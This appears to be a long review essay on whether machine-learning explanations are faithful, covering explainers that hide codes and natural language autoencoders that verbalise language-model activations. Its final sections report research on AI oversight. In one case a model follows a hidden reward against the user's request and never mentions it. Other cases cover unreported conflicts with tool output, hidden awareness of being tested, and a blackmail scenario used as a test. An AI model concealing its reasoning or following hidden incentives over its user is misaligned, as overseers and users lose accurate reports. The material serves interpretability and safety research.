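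EVAL-X can score an explanation that encodes above one that doesn't. Suppose a, b and c are fair coins, and the label copies a with probability 0.9 when c is heads and b with probability 0.9 when c is tails. A selector that may show only one coin looks at c and shows whichever coin the label copies. Given only that a is heads, the label is heads with probability 0.7, but a reader who also knows that the selector chose a can infer that c is heads and raise this to 0.9. The explanation encodes because the choice of coin reveals c, which stays hidden. EVAL-X gives it an average log probability of −0.44 (higher is better), against −0.61 for always showing a, which doesn't encode.

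Puli and colleagues therefore call EVAL-X a weak detector. They proved that an explanation that doesn't encode always gets its highest possible score. Here, that explanation would show both c and the coin that the label copies. It needs two features, so with a limit of one, an encoding explanation can score highest. REAL-X has the same weakness. In a simulation with two additional irrelevant coins and a one-feature limit, it learned the encoding selection for at least 80 per cent of inputs. Training on random masks stops the predictor from learning a code, but the selector can still choose features using information that the explanation doesn't show.

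Their stricter score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α · (average information that the selection gives about the label, beyond the visible values)

To estimate the penalty, they train a model to guess whether the selector would choose those features, once from the visible values alone and once from the visible values and the label. If the label improves the guess, the selection carries information about the label beyond what the visible values provide. An explanation that doesn't encode always scores at least as well as an empty one, which gets −0.69 when there are two equally common classes, so a score below that of the empty explanation indicates encoding.

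One test compared EVAL-X and STRIPE-X scores on images made of four patches, in which a colour decides whether the upper or the lower photograph of a cat or dog sets the label. EVAL-X gave −0.41 to an explanation that showed the right animal but not the colour, which was better than the −0.61 it gave to one that always showed the same patch. STRIPE-X gave the first −0.87 and the second −0.61. When limited to one patch, REAL-X chose the right animal and hid the colour for every image.

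The team also asked Llama 3, a language model, to judge short reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow". Some ended with an instruction to reverse the adjectives. The prompt told the model to list every word it had based its choice on. For more than 70 per cent of the reviews, it listed the adjective that applied to the film but not the closing sentence that determined which adjective applied. Its STRIPE-X score was −2.78.

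STRIPE-X can miss a slight leak if its weight α is fixed (the team used 20), because the α needed to expose an encoding explanation depends on how much the selection reveals. The score also inherits EVAL-X's errors. Puli and colleagues describe an evaluator that wrongly predicts "yes" whenever it receives one particular noise feature and "no" whenever it receives another. An explanation that picks between these two features gets a perfect EVAL-X score by showing only noise.

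### Selectors and predictors for text

Language researchers have studied the same problem in work on rationalization, where a selector extracts a passage and a predictor classifies the text from that passage alone. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, show a positive beer review from which the selector extracted only a full stop. Full stops are unrelated to whether a review is positive in the dataset as a whole, but they become informative if the selector tends to pick them from positive reviews and something else from negative ones. The link between full stops and praise then exists only in the selector's output, so cleaning the dataset can't remove it.

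To show how easily a predictor learns from meaningless fragments, Liu and colleagues trained a selector only to keep 10 per cent of each review, with no reward for accuracy. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95 per cent accuracy on the training reviews. A predictor trained on full reviews reached only about 58 per cent on the same fragments, so the fragments contained little real sentiment. But the first predictor did not do well on new reviews, so it may have memorised some of the fragments. L2X's code on MNIST is stronger evidence of encoding because it worked on test images.

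Their remedy adds a third network, the attacker, which extracts a fragment of the same review to make the predictor give the wrong answer. If the predictor treats a full stop as a sign of a positive review, the attacker can take a full stop from a negative one. The predictor is then trained to answer fifty-fifty on the attacker's fragments, so such signals stop working. This training reduced the attacker's success rate from very high to around 50 per cent, about chance level.

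The selections were also closer to the passages people had marked. On reviews of beers' appearance, with about 10 per cent of the text selected, the match rose from 48.8 to 57.8 out of 100, and it rose in all nine beer settings. Liu and colleagues ran the text experiments with one random seed. The match shows that the selector found relevant text, but these experiments had no separate classifier to explain.

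Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, explain an existing classifier. Their explainer sends a few words to a second model that guesses the classifier's decision, and they train the two models together. To prevent trivial codes for the decision, they forbid very common words such as "the" and hide the decision from the explainer most of the time. They also keep the guessing model simple, because a powerful one might guess well even from bad explanations. These rules make a code harder to form, but the explainer could still use any two ordinary words to signal the decision.

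### What a frozen classifier prevents

A frozen classifier blocks the simplest codes because it can't learn them. LAX's classifier, f0, finished training before the adapter existed, so it never learned to associate a mask cell with a digit, and the masked image has to contain something that f0 already responds to. Coarse masks would not be enough on their own. LAX's 8 by 8 grid could signal any of 64 classes by which single cell is open, and the adapter could choose that cell to match f0's answer because it reads the features that f0 uses to compute it.

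What the classifier responds to in a masked input can still be accidental. For example, a ResNet-50 mistook a partly blacked-out image of a flatworm for a jigsaw puzzle. An explainer can find masks that happen to produce the wanted class, much as the second recipe found words that worked on EVAL-X.

Even when the classifier is frozen, the explainer can use information that it hides. Suppose a photograph shows a cat and a dog, and the classifier narrowly prefers "cat". An explainer that targets the predicted class will show only the cat, and the classifier will then confidently answer "cat". The explainer's choice of animal reveals the decision, but the heatmap doesn't show why the classifier preferred "cat". Showing a separate mask for each class, as Stalder and colleagues do, at least lets the reader see that the photograph also contains a dog.

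A heatmap reveals a frozen classifier's control flow only in some cases. Imagine a frozen classifier that examines the left lung if the scan has a tag and the right lung if it doesn't. Hiding the tag makes the classifier switch to the right lung, so the heatmap for a tagged scan has to include the tag. For an untagged scan, hiding the empty corner where the tag would be changes nothing, so the heatmap can show only the right lung, even though the empty corner determined which lung the classifier examined.

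A network trained on the explainer's own masks may have learned to predict the label from the masks themselves, and freezing it afterwards preserves what it learned. Jethani and colleagues make the same objection to ROAR, a test that retrains a model on inputs masked according to the explanation, because the retrained model can also learn to use the masks this way. A copy fine-tuned on random masks can't learn this from them, because random masks don't depend on the input.

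## Explanations in sentences, and training them to resemble human ones

A sentence can tell a doctor whether the classifier responded to a tag printed in the corner of a scan or to the absence of one, whereas a heatmap can only mark the corner. But a network that writes sentences can more easily learn to pass on the answer in code, because text offers many more ways to do this than a mask does. Researchers usually keep the text readable by training on explanations that people wrote, which pulls the explainer towards the reasons people would give.

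### Why readable text needs its own loss term

Suppose an explainer writes a sentence about a scan, and a second network must recover f0's answer from that sentence alone. If the two networks train together and the loss rewards only correct recovery, the loss does not favour ordinary English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes the extreme case for a system in which one network turns a model's internal state into text and another rebuilds the state from that text. The two networks could give each word a private meaning, so that the state is rebuilt correctly but a human reader learns nothing from the text.

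Researchers can prevent this by starting from a language model that already writes well and changing few of its weights, or by letting the explainer choose only from a list of ready-made phrases. They can also add a plausibility loss, which is low when the output resembles explanations that people wrote. But those people usually explained why the correct answer is correct, and they knew nothing about the classifier. Radiologists explaining a diagnosis would mention lesions, not the tag that f0 mostly relies on.

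Suppose f0 gives a probability of 0.88 to a scan with a lesion and a tag, and an explainer may name only one of the two. An image generator checks each sentence by drawing a scan with just the named feature. f0 gives 0.27 to the scan with the lesion and 0.73 to the scan with the tag, so the gaps from the original probability are 0.61 and 0.15. Suppose the plausibility loss also adds a penalty α to any sentence that mentions a tag. If α is below 0.46, the sentence about the tag still has the lower sum of gap and penalty. If α is above 0.46, training produces the sentence about the lesion, although f0 hasn't changed.

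Training on human explanations pulls an explainer away from the classifier's own reasons most strongly when the classifier is wrong. f0 gives 0.73 to a healthy patient's scan that carries the tag, but no radiologist has written a sentence explaining why a healthy patient has the disease. An explainer trained on human sentences will probably reuse one about a lesion, so the doctor will read about a lesion that isn't there. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that persuasive but unfaithful explanations can hide spurious correlations of this kind, particularly in high-stakes settings.

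### Human highlights and a classifier tuned to fit them

Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2021), in *UNIREX*, put accuracy, faithfulness and plausibility into one loss. Their explanations are highlighted words, not sentences. An extractor scores each word of a text, and the words with the highest scores form the explanation. The loss is

L = T + α_c · C + α_s · S + α_p · P

T is the task loss, C and S are low when comprehensiveness and sufficiency are good, and P measures how far the extractor's scores are from the words people marked.

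Choosing the highest-scoring words has no useful gradient, so C and S can't update the extractor if it is a separate network from the classifier. The extractor then learns only from P, so it learns to highlight what people highlight, while C and S tune the classifier until it depends on those words. The resulting explanations describe the tuned classifier, f1.

Results on short movie reviews show how much of the faithfulness comes from that tuning. Integrated gradients, in the first row, is a standard method that adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.

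| Source of the highlights | Classifier tuned to fit them? | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | No | 0.119 | 0.258 | 93.8% |
| Extractor trained on human highlights | No | 0.142 | 0.255 | 94.9% |
| Extractor trained on human highlights | Yes | 0.319 | 0.167 | 93.8% |
| Human highlights themselves | Yes | 0.232 | 0.249 | 93.8% |
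| Words that people left unmarked | Yes | 0.242 | 0.357 | 93.5% |
| Random words | Yes | 0.171 | 0.327 | 94.1% |

An extractor trained to imitate people did hardly better than integrated gradients when the classifier was trained only on its task. Tuning the classifier more than doubled comprehensiveness, although the extractor received no gradient from the comprehensiveness term. After tuning, even random words scored higher on comprehensiveness than integrated gradients did on an untuned classifier, and words that people had left unmarked scored about as well as words they had marked. Sufficiency was harder to improve by tuning, and it got worse for random and unmarked words.

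Human-like highlights can also mislead people about a model's mistakes. Chan and colleagues added human highlights to the training of A2R, an existing method that picks words and predicts from those words alone. The resulting highlights closely matched human ones. But five people who used them to guess which of two answers the model had given were right only 41.2 per cent of the time. They often guessed wrong because the model gave the wrong answer while its highlights supported the right one. They also felt more confident with these highlights than with those of any other trained method.

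Plausibility and faithfulness are just as easy to confuse when the explanations are heatmaps. Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, train chest X-ray classifiers with a loss that is low when the brightest parts of the Grad-CAM heatmap fall inside boxes that radiologists drew around the disease. They then measure how much of the heatmap lies inside the same boxes and call this spatial faithfulness, but it measures plausibility because people drew the boxes.

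### WeNLEX turns sentences back into X-rays

*WeNLEX* aims for readable sentences with far fewer human examples, using only five sentences written by clinicians for each of seven diagnoses. Rio-Torto, Cardoso and Teixeira, who developed it, argue that an explainer trained on one human sentence per image learns the annotators' reasons and not the classifier's. Such training also can't cover the classifier's mistakes, because nobody has written explanations for every wrong answer.

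For each diagnosis that the classifier marks as positive or uncertain, a text encoder receives the classifier's image features, its full set of predictions and the name of the diagnosis. Most of the encoder's weights stay frozen, and training adjusts small added parts. The encoder outputs an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents a sentence.

The plausibility loss compares these embeddings with the embeddings of the five clinicians' sentences for the same diagnosis. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how far apart two groups of points are:

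MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 · average k(x, y)

Here, the x are the generated embeddings, the y are the clinicians' embeddings, and k is a similarity that equals 1 for identical embeddings and approaches 0 for distant ones. Suppose five clinicians' sentences are all very different. If every generated sentence copies the same one, the loss is 1 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.8. If the generated sentences copy all five equally often, the loss is 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0. The loss therefore discourages repetition, but because it compares whole groups, it would be zero even if the explainer assigned the five sentences to patients at random.

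Two further losses have to tie each sentence to the X-ray and to the classifier. An image generator G turns the embedding e_k for diagnosis k into a grey image of 224 by 224 pixels, and the classifier f processes this image like an X-ray:

reconstruction loss = distance between h(x) and the average over k of h(G(e_k))

classification loss = cross-entropy between f's prediction for diagnosis k on x and on G(e_k)

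Here h(x) denotes the features that an early block of the classifier computes from the X-ray x. The reconstruction loss averages over diagnoses because the features of one X-ray reflect all its diagnoses. The classification loss uses the classifier's own prediction as its target, not the true label.

The explainer and G could still satisfy both losses by using sentences as a code. The paper describes no separate training of G on pairs of sentences and X-rays, so G appears to learn together with the explainer. If so, nothing requires G to draw what a sentence describes. Freezing the classifier only limits which images are useful. The embedding for a sentence about the left lung could make G draw a pattern on the right, as long as the classifier's features come out the same. L2X's predictor learned its pixel code in a similar way, by training alongside the selector.

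The losses also never involve words. During training the explainer produces only embeddings, and a decoder turns them into text when someone asks for an explanation. Because an embedding's 768 numbers can hold details that a short sentence can't, G may use information the reader never sees. The decoder reproduced ordinary sentences well, scoring 85.9 on BLEU-4, which measures overlap in sequences of up to four words. But the team reports no test of whether encoding the printed sentence again would lead the classifier to the same prediction.

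Training also sets the balance between the losses. Each loss L_i contributes L_i / (2σ_i²) + log(1 + σ_i²), where σ_i is learned. The σ_i that minimizes this term gives a loss of 0.1 a weight of 2, a loss of 1 a weight of 0.5, and a loss of 3 a weight of 0.23. A faithfulness loss that stays high therefore gets a smaller weight than a plausibility loss that falls quickly.

The team compared several versions. The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well the classifier itself performs, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The evidence score, also out of 100, measures how closely the findings mentioned in a sentence match those the classifier predicted.

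| Training of the explainer | Classifier | AUC | Evidence score | Answers flipped by covering | Match with clinicians' sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One human sentence per example | Trained jointly | 64.08 | 10.37 | 97.63% | 48.00 |
| Plausibility loss only | Frozen | 65.13 | 7.60 | 91.95% | 50.39 |
| Plausibility and reconstruction | Frozen | 65.13 | 9.30 | 92.48% | 47.50 |
| All three losses | Frozen | 65.13 | 9.40 | 91.48% | 47.35 |
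| All three losses | Trained jointly | 67.34 | 10.61 | 95.65% | 45.38 |

The reconstruction loss raised the evidence score and lowered the match with clinicians' sentences, as one would expect from a trade-off, but the gains were small. Across three training runs with different random seeds, the evidence score had a standard deviation of about 1.2, so the increase from 9.30 to 9.40 could easily be chance.

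Joint training improved the classifier's AUC by 2.21 points, which the team takes as evidence that interpretability need not reduce accuracy. The explainer writes one sentence per diagnosis, and it wrote 1,115 sentences for the jointly trained classifier but 1,038 for the frozen one. The joint version's better scores therefore come from a classifier that makes different diagnoses from the frozen one.

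### What covering part of an image can test

The column for flipped answers comes from a deletion test. CheXagent, a model trained on chest X-rays and text, finds the area a sentence refers to. Software covers that area, and the team counts how often the classifier changes its answer. When the explainer was trained only to write sentences like clinicians', covering these areas flipped 91.95 per cent of answers, slightly more than when it was trained with all three losses. Without the faithfulness losses, the explainer still received the classifier's features and predictions as input, but adding those losses made no visible difference on this test.

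The baseline trained on one human sentence per example has the highest flip rate, 97.63 per cent, although the team considers this type of explanation unfaithful. The baseline has its own classifier, which has a lower AUC and may change its answer more easily when part of an image is missing, so the flip rates aren't directly comparable. The team reports no control with boxes of the same size in random places, so it's unclear how many of the frozen classifier's answers would have flipped regardless of what the sentence said.

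A second experiment suggests that the test depends mostly on location. The team replaced the clinicians' sentences with versions that GPT-4o had simplified for lay readers, then retrained the explainer. In one example, "basilar opacity" became "widened areas". The evidence score fell from 9.40 to 4.03, partly because the evidence detector recognises only medical language, but the flip rate stayed at 91.43 per cent. The simplified sentences still named roughly the right part of the lung, which is all CheXagent needs to place the box.

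The test goes back to *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification* (Wojciechowski, Lango and Dušek, 2024), in which people covered the regions that an explanation named, up to half of the image. Covering the regions named by the paper's own method changed the classifier's answer for 88 per cent of images. The figure was 60 per cent for another method and 50 per cent for an ordinary image captioner. Covering the main object described in a caption is thus enough to change about half of the answers.

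Their method uses no human-written explanations. It finds the ten neurons that contributed most to a decision, uses an existing tool to describe in a phrase what excites each one, and has GPT-4 write up the list. Annotators found invented information in 8 per cent of the texts and omissions in 44 per cent. In another test, readers used the explanation to choose up to five neurons from a list. Switching those neurons off changed 66 per cent of the model's answers, against about 20 per cent for the other methods. An explanation is less likely to pass this test just by naming the main object. But the neuron descriptions in the list came from the same tool that had supplied the phrases for the explanation, so readers could match the wording.

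Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, object that covering a region can't separate explanations that refer to the same pixels. "Snake body" and "scaly texture" lead to nearly the same mask, although a classifier could use the texture and ignore the shape. In their method, FaithTrace, language models propose phrases, and the method ranks each phrase t by its influence on the class score g:

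influence of t = ∇g(z) · v_t

z is the frozen classifier's feature vector for the image. v_t is the direction in which z would have to move to match the phrase better, according to CLIP, a model that compares images with text. For a photograph of a brambling, a small bird, FaithTrace chose "orange mottled plumage", while an earlier method chose "birdseed".

FaithTrace's phrases are already readable, so it needs no plausibility loss. However, its influence score is a gradient, so it has the same limits as a saliency map. FaithTrace also can't choose a phrase that the language models never proposed, and a model asked to describe a disease may not mention the scanner.

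### CAuSE and interchange interventions

*CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) compares the internals of the classifier and the explainer instead of covering the input. It explains frozen classifiers that take an image and text together, such as one that judges whether a meme is offensive. The classifier has an encoder, which turns the input into a vector c, and a head, a small network that turns c into class probabilities.

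The explainer starts from c. A small network converts c into a form that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, can use as its first token, and GPT-2 writes the explanation. At each position in the text, GPT-2 scores every word in its vocabulary. An aggregator adds up these scores over all positions and converts the total into a vector the size of c. A replica of the classifier's head then turns this vector into class probabilities. Four losses train the system:

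L = text loss + imitation loss + interchange loss + weight loss

The text loss trains GPT-2 to predict human-written explanations word by word. The imitation loss is the KL divergence between the replica's probabilities and those of the classifier's head, and the weight loss measures how far apart their weights are.

The interchange loss is the unusual one. It uses interchange interventions, which run two inputs through a network, copy some internal values from one run into the other, and record the output. These can distinguish f0 from the tuned f1 = sigmoid(3·x1 + x2 − 2), although the two agree on every training scan. Suppose we copy the tag's contribution to the score from a scan with both features into the run for a blank scan. In f0 the contribution is 3, so the blank scan's score becomes 1 and the probability 0.73. In f1 the contribution is 1, so the score becomes −1 and the probability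 0.27.

At each step, CAuSE makes such swaps in the head and the replica at the same time, for a random 20 per cent of their neurons, and penalises any difference between the two outputs. With an imitation loss alone, the replica could reach the same answers in a different way. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues calculate that 111 steps are almost certain to include each of the 557,440 neurons at least once.

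Human reasons still influence the explainer through the text loss. Two of the three datasets came with human-written explanations. For the third, Hateful Memes, GPT-4o wrote the explanations, and people checked and edited them. The text loss uses only examples that the classifier got right. On the others, the explainer is trained only to reproduce the classifier's answer, so its training includes no example explanations of mistakes.

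### Whether the theorem covers the printed text

The main theorem states that if the replica is identical to the classifier's head, the explainer as a whole is a causal abstraction of the classifier, meaning that matching interventions on the two models have matching effects on their outputs. The theorem relies on a lemma that GPT-2, together with the networks before and after it, returns c unchanged. The team proves the lemma for an idealised case with two neurons and fixed, equal weights.

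The proof has a gap even in that case. It considers swaps between identical inputs and concludes that equal outputs require equal vectors. But with two classes, the output depends only on the difference between the two class scores, and many vectors give the same difference. For example, f0 gives a score of 2 to both (1, 1) and (4, 0). Swaps between different inputs would rule out most of these alternatives, so the lemma may be repairable. In practice, training reduces the losses but doesn't bring them to zero.

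*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm if the map may be arbitrarily complex. A causal abstraction that relies on such a map is therefore no evidence of how the network works. In CAuSE, the map between the head and the replica is simple, because each neuron in the head corresponds to one neuron in the replica. But the route from c through GPT-2 and the aggregator is a large trained network, so a match at the end of it is weaker evidence.

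The theorem is also about vectors, not the words that readers see. The aggregator receives GPT-2's scores for its whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, not just the words GPT-2 prints. If GPT-2 and the aggregator returned c unchanged, the scores of unprinted words would have to contain most of c, because a ten-word sentence can't hold hundreds of precise numbers. Adding the scores over positions also discards word order. After training, the team drops the aggregator and the replica and keeps only GPT-2 and the small network that feeds it. Even a complete proof would therefore not show that the printed sentence gives the classifier's reasons.

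### CAuSE's results and the photograph of a storm

To measure faithfulness, the team introduced a score called Counterfactual Consistency via Multimodal Representation (CCMR). For each test input they look for a change to c that makes the classifier switch to another class. They feed the changed c to the explainer and check whether it switches to the same class. According to the published algorithm, the explainer's class comes from the replica. Sometimes the explainer's output contains none of the possible classes, so the team also reports a composite score, the harmonic mean of CCMR and the share of usable outputs. These are the results on Hateful Memes for two of the four classifiers:

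| Classifier | Losses | CCMR | Usable outputs | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP+MFB | Text only | 83.00 | 10.20% | 18.16 |
| | Text and imitation | 67.86 | 5.71% | 10.53 |
| | All four | 55.40 | 50.10% | 52.65 |
| FLAVA | Text only | 36.36 | 2.37% | 4.45 |
| | Text and imitation | 34.97 | 64.00% | 45.23 |
| | All four | 49.68 | 16.76% | 25.06 |

For CLIP+MFB, the composite score nearly triples compared with text alone, but the whole gain comes from more usable outputs, and CCMR falls. For FLAVA, the explainer trained with all four losses has the best CCMR, but the simpler version has a higher composite score because it produces nearly four times as many usable outputs. Across four classifiers and three datasets, all four losses together gave the best composite score in 10 of 12 cases. In three of those 10, the margin was less than 1.5 points, and the experiments used a single random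 seed.

CCMR checks only the class named in the explanation, so an explainer could write "offensive because" followed by any clause and still get a perfect score, as long as the first word changed when the classifier's answer did.

CAuSE's explanations usually resembled human ones less than the text-only version's did. For FLAVA on VQA-X, a dataset of questions about photographs, BLEU-4 was 0.07 for CAuSE and 0.45 for the text-only version. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, because a faithful explanation should differ from human text if the classifier's reasons differ from people's. That is true, but badly written text also differs from human text, so a low match with human explanations is no evidence of faithfulness. Annotators rated CAuSE's fluency on VQA-X at 2.55 out of 5, against 3.05 for the text-only version, and one explanation began "This answer bathroom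 is a bathroom".

Better evidence comes from a comparison with LIME, which was not used in the training. A model that can read both images and text ranked the explanations of one classifier, VisualBERT, by how well they fitted the answer and the words and image regions that LIME had marked as important. A clear win earned 2 points. CAuSE averaged 1.08, 1.15 and 1.01 on the three datasets, and the text-only version averaged 0.98, 0.96 and 0.87. The differences are small, but CAuSE scored higher on all three datasets.

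In other cases the additional losses left the text unchanged. For one antisemitic meme, CAuSE and the text-only version generated the same sentence, which said the meme "promotes negative stereotypes about people who are Muslim". The paper attributes the error to missing historical context, but the sentence could also be a stock phrase from the training explanations. Neither account shows what the classifier responded to.

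One example is a photograph from VQA-X with the question "Is a storm going on?", to which the classifier answered yes. The text-only version wrote "the answer is in the sky above the clouds", which is closer to the human explanation but leaves out the classifier's answer. CAuSE wrote "yes because it is black and white". The team suggests that the classifier may rely on the lack of colour instead of on dark clouds. If so, CAuSE's explanation reveals a shortcut much like f0's reliance on the tag, which an explainer trained only to sound human would probably have missed.

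GPT-2 could also have picked up the phrase from its training text, since people may well mention black and white when explaining, for example, why a photograph looks old. Researchers could help to decide between the two possibilities by removing the colour from photographs of calm skies and checking whether the classifier starts to answer yes, but the team reports no such experiment. Its annotators still gave the explanation a high score for relatedness, on the grounds that it exposed a shortcut, although they had no way to know whether the shortcut was real.

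## Explainers that put a language model's internal states into words

CAuSE trained GPT-2 on explanations that people had written or checked, to turn a classifier's internal vector into a sentence. Researchers now apply similar tools to large language models, whose internal states nobody can label by hand.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Later layers use these activations to compute the next token. An activation may encode the topic of the text, a guess about the user or a word that will come several tokens later, but people can't read this information directly from the numbers.

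*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes a way to turn activations into readable text without human-written explanations.

### Turning an activation into text and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two fine-tuned copies of the model under study, the target. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation h in the place where a word would normally go, and writes a description z of under 500 tokens. The second copy, the reconstructor R, reads only z and outputs a vector. Training reduces the squared distance between that vector and the original activation:

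L = average over h and z of ‖h − R(z)‖²

The team reports the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. An FVE of 0.7 means the squared error is 30 per cent of the squared error from always guessing the average.

The gradient of L trains the reconstructor directly, but it can't pass through the choice of words to the verbalizer. The verbalizer is therefore trained with reinforcement learning, which makes a description more likely the closer the reconstructor gets to h from it. The target stays frozen and only supplies activations. In LAX, the frozen classifier also scored every masked image. In an NLA, the reconstructor does the scoring and is trained alongside the verbalizer, so freezing the target doesn't stop the two from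 developing a code.

The team keeps the text readable mainly by starting training with summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. It did this because unmodified copies of the target, which had never received an activation in place of a word, wrote nonsense, and in some early runs the text became garbled even as FVE rose. Opus read a truncated text and listed the four or five features a language model would most likely use to predict what came next. For a passage on Korean history that broke off at "Annals of the Jos", one item was the need to complete the name of the Joseon dynasty. The verbalizer learned to write such summaries from the activation at the end of each text, and the reconstructor learned to recover the activation from the summary. This warm start alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

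During the reinforcement learning that followed, a KL penalty kept the verbalizer's word choices close to those it had learned in the warm start. But Opus 4.5 wrote its summaries without seeing the activations, so they are guesses about what a language model would be computing, and the team acknowledges that they introduce unknown biases. The penalty therefore shares a weakness with WeNLEX's plausibility loss, because both favour descriptions that resemble someone else's idea of the reasons.

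For three Claude models, training raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8. To check whether the descriptions contained a hidden code, the team paraphrased them, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French before giving them to the reconstructor. FVE fell only slightly, so little of the information lies in the exact wording or order. It fell much more when the team rewrote the descriptions to remove contradictory claims. The team expected this, because rewriting removes information. But contradictory claims can't all be true, so the reconstructor probably uses some false ones.

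### From "rabbit" to "mouse"

The reconstructor also lets researchers test a description against the target's behaviour. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before Opus had written any of the second line, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit. The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese", ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the activation:

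Δ = R(edited text) − R(original text)

new h = h + α · ‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

At a high enough strength α, Opus stopped ending the couplet on "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The change succeeded only about half the time, and some completions were odd. When the team replaced the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited text, the rhyme didn't change. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located rhyme planning.

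An edit that contains "mouse" might make that word more likely regardless of what the activation meant, so the team ran a second experiment. The instructions to Opus included a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA's descriptions did. After the team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, Opus gave odd numbers far more often than after a random change to the activation, even though neither word names a number. The behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the team couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

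### Identifying a state without explaining it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, by Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld, argues that reconstruction tests whether a description contains enough information to reconstruct a state, not whether the description is true. Their example description says that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim identifies the state and may be all the reconstructor needs. The second describes what the state does. If someone replaced the second with a false claim, that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as far as the new words moved the reconstructed vector, not because the claim was false.

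The two-input classifier f0 shows the same problem. If its inputs serve as its internal state, a scan with both a lesion and a tag has the state (1, 1). A reconstructor can recover (1, 1) exactly from either "lesion and tag present, and the lesion matters more" or "lesion and tag present, and the tag matters more", so both descriptions have zero error even though only the second is true of f0.

Editing the description can show which one is false. Changing "lesion and tag present" to "only the lesion present" gives the state (1, 0), and f0's probability of disease falls from 0.88 to 0.27. Changing it to "only the tag present" lowers the probability just to 0.73, so the tag matters more. Šekrst and Geld propose a similar check for NLAs, in which researchers would edit a characterizing clause and run both versions through the reconstructor. If the reconstruction stays the same, the score didn't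 support the clause, and they should mark it as unverified. If the reconstruction changes, they can add the difference to the target's activation and see whether the target behaves as the clause implies.

The rhyme and reward experiments already work this way, and Šekrst and Geld accept that both show a causal link between the state and the output. But they read the reward result more narrowly than the team does. The added vector carries the content of the edit, so Opus may respond as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalized. The state could be a belief about the reward, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs, and the experiment doesn't show which.

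Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some connection between the score and the truth of the claims. When they deleted single claims from descriptions, removing true claims worsened the reconstruction more than removing false ones, though the trend was noisy. Removing false claims related to the text also did more damage than removing unrelated ones, which Šekrst and Geld take as evidence that the reconstructor responds to a claim's closeness to the subject rather than its truth. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. All the deleted claims concerned the text Opus had read, so the experiment didn't test any claim about what Opus was computing.

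The developers concede much of this. They call the verbalizer a black box that could infer more than the activation contains, and they advise readers to trust themes over details. They also give more weight to claims that recur at several tokens, because those claims were more often true. They treat descriptions as hypotheses and look for other evidence.

Early versions of Opus 4.6, for example, sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned that language well before the answer began, which led the team to suspect faulty training data. They then found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, and Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that Opus had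 computed the answer in advance, and results from a separate method that traces the influence of internal features supported this.

Anthropic was less careful in its public announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, which describes activations as encoding "Claude's thoughts" and the method as one that "does speak for itself". Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who reads this will treat the method's descriptions as testimony, or treat a missing description as proof of innocence.

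Independent evidence is hardest to find when a model may be concealing something, which is also when people most want the tool. One of Anthropic's safety tests gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer who is about to replace it. Opus 4.6 declined, and its written reasoning in one run never mentioned a test, but an NLA description included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Nobody can directly observe whether Opus believed this, so the team changed conditions that should affect the belief. They compared tests with ordinary use, pushed the activations towards or away from awareness of being tested, and rewrote test prompts to look more realistic.

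The NLA measure mostly changed as they expected. It flagged a transcript if the description of any of 50 randomly chosen tokens referred to a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations it flagged more than 5 per cent of transcripts, compared with 4 per cent of ordinary coding sessions, and in 7 of those 10 Opus never wrote that it suspected a test. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state that merely tracked artificial-looking prompts would react the same way to the same changes. The measure also misses cases. On the blackmail test it flagged fewer transcripts than a separate grader that looked for suspicions Opus had written down, and even tokens right beside a written suspicion had descriptions that didn't mention one.

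### Whose knowledge the description contains

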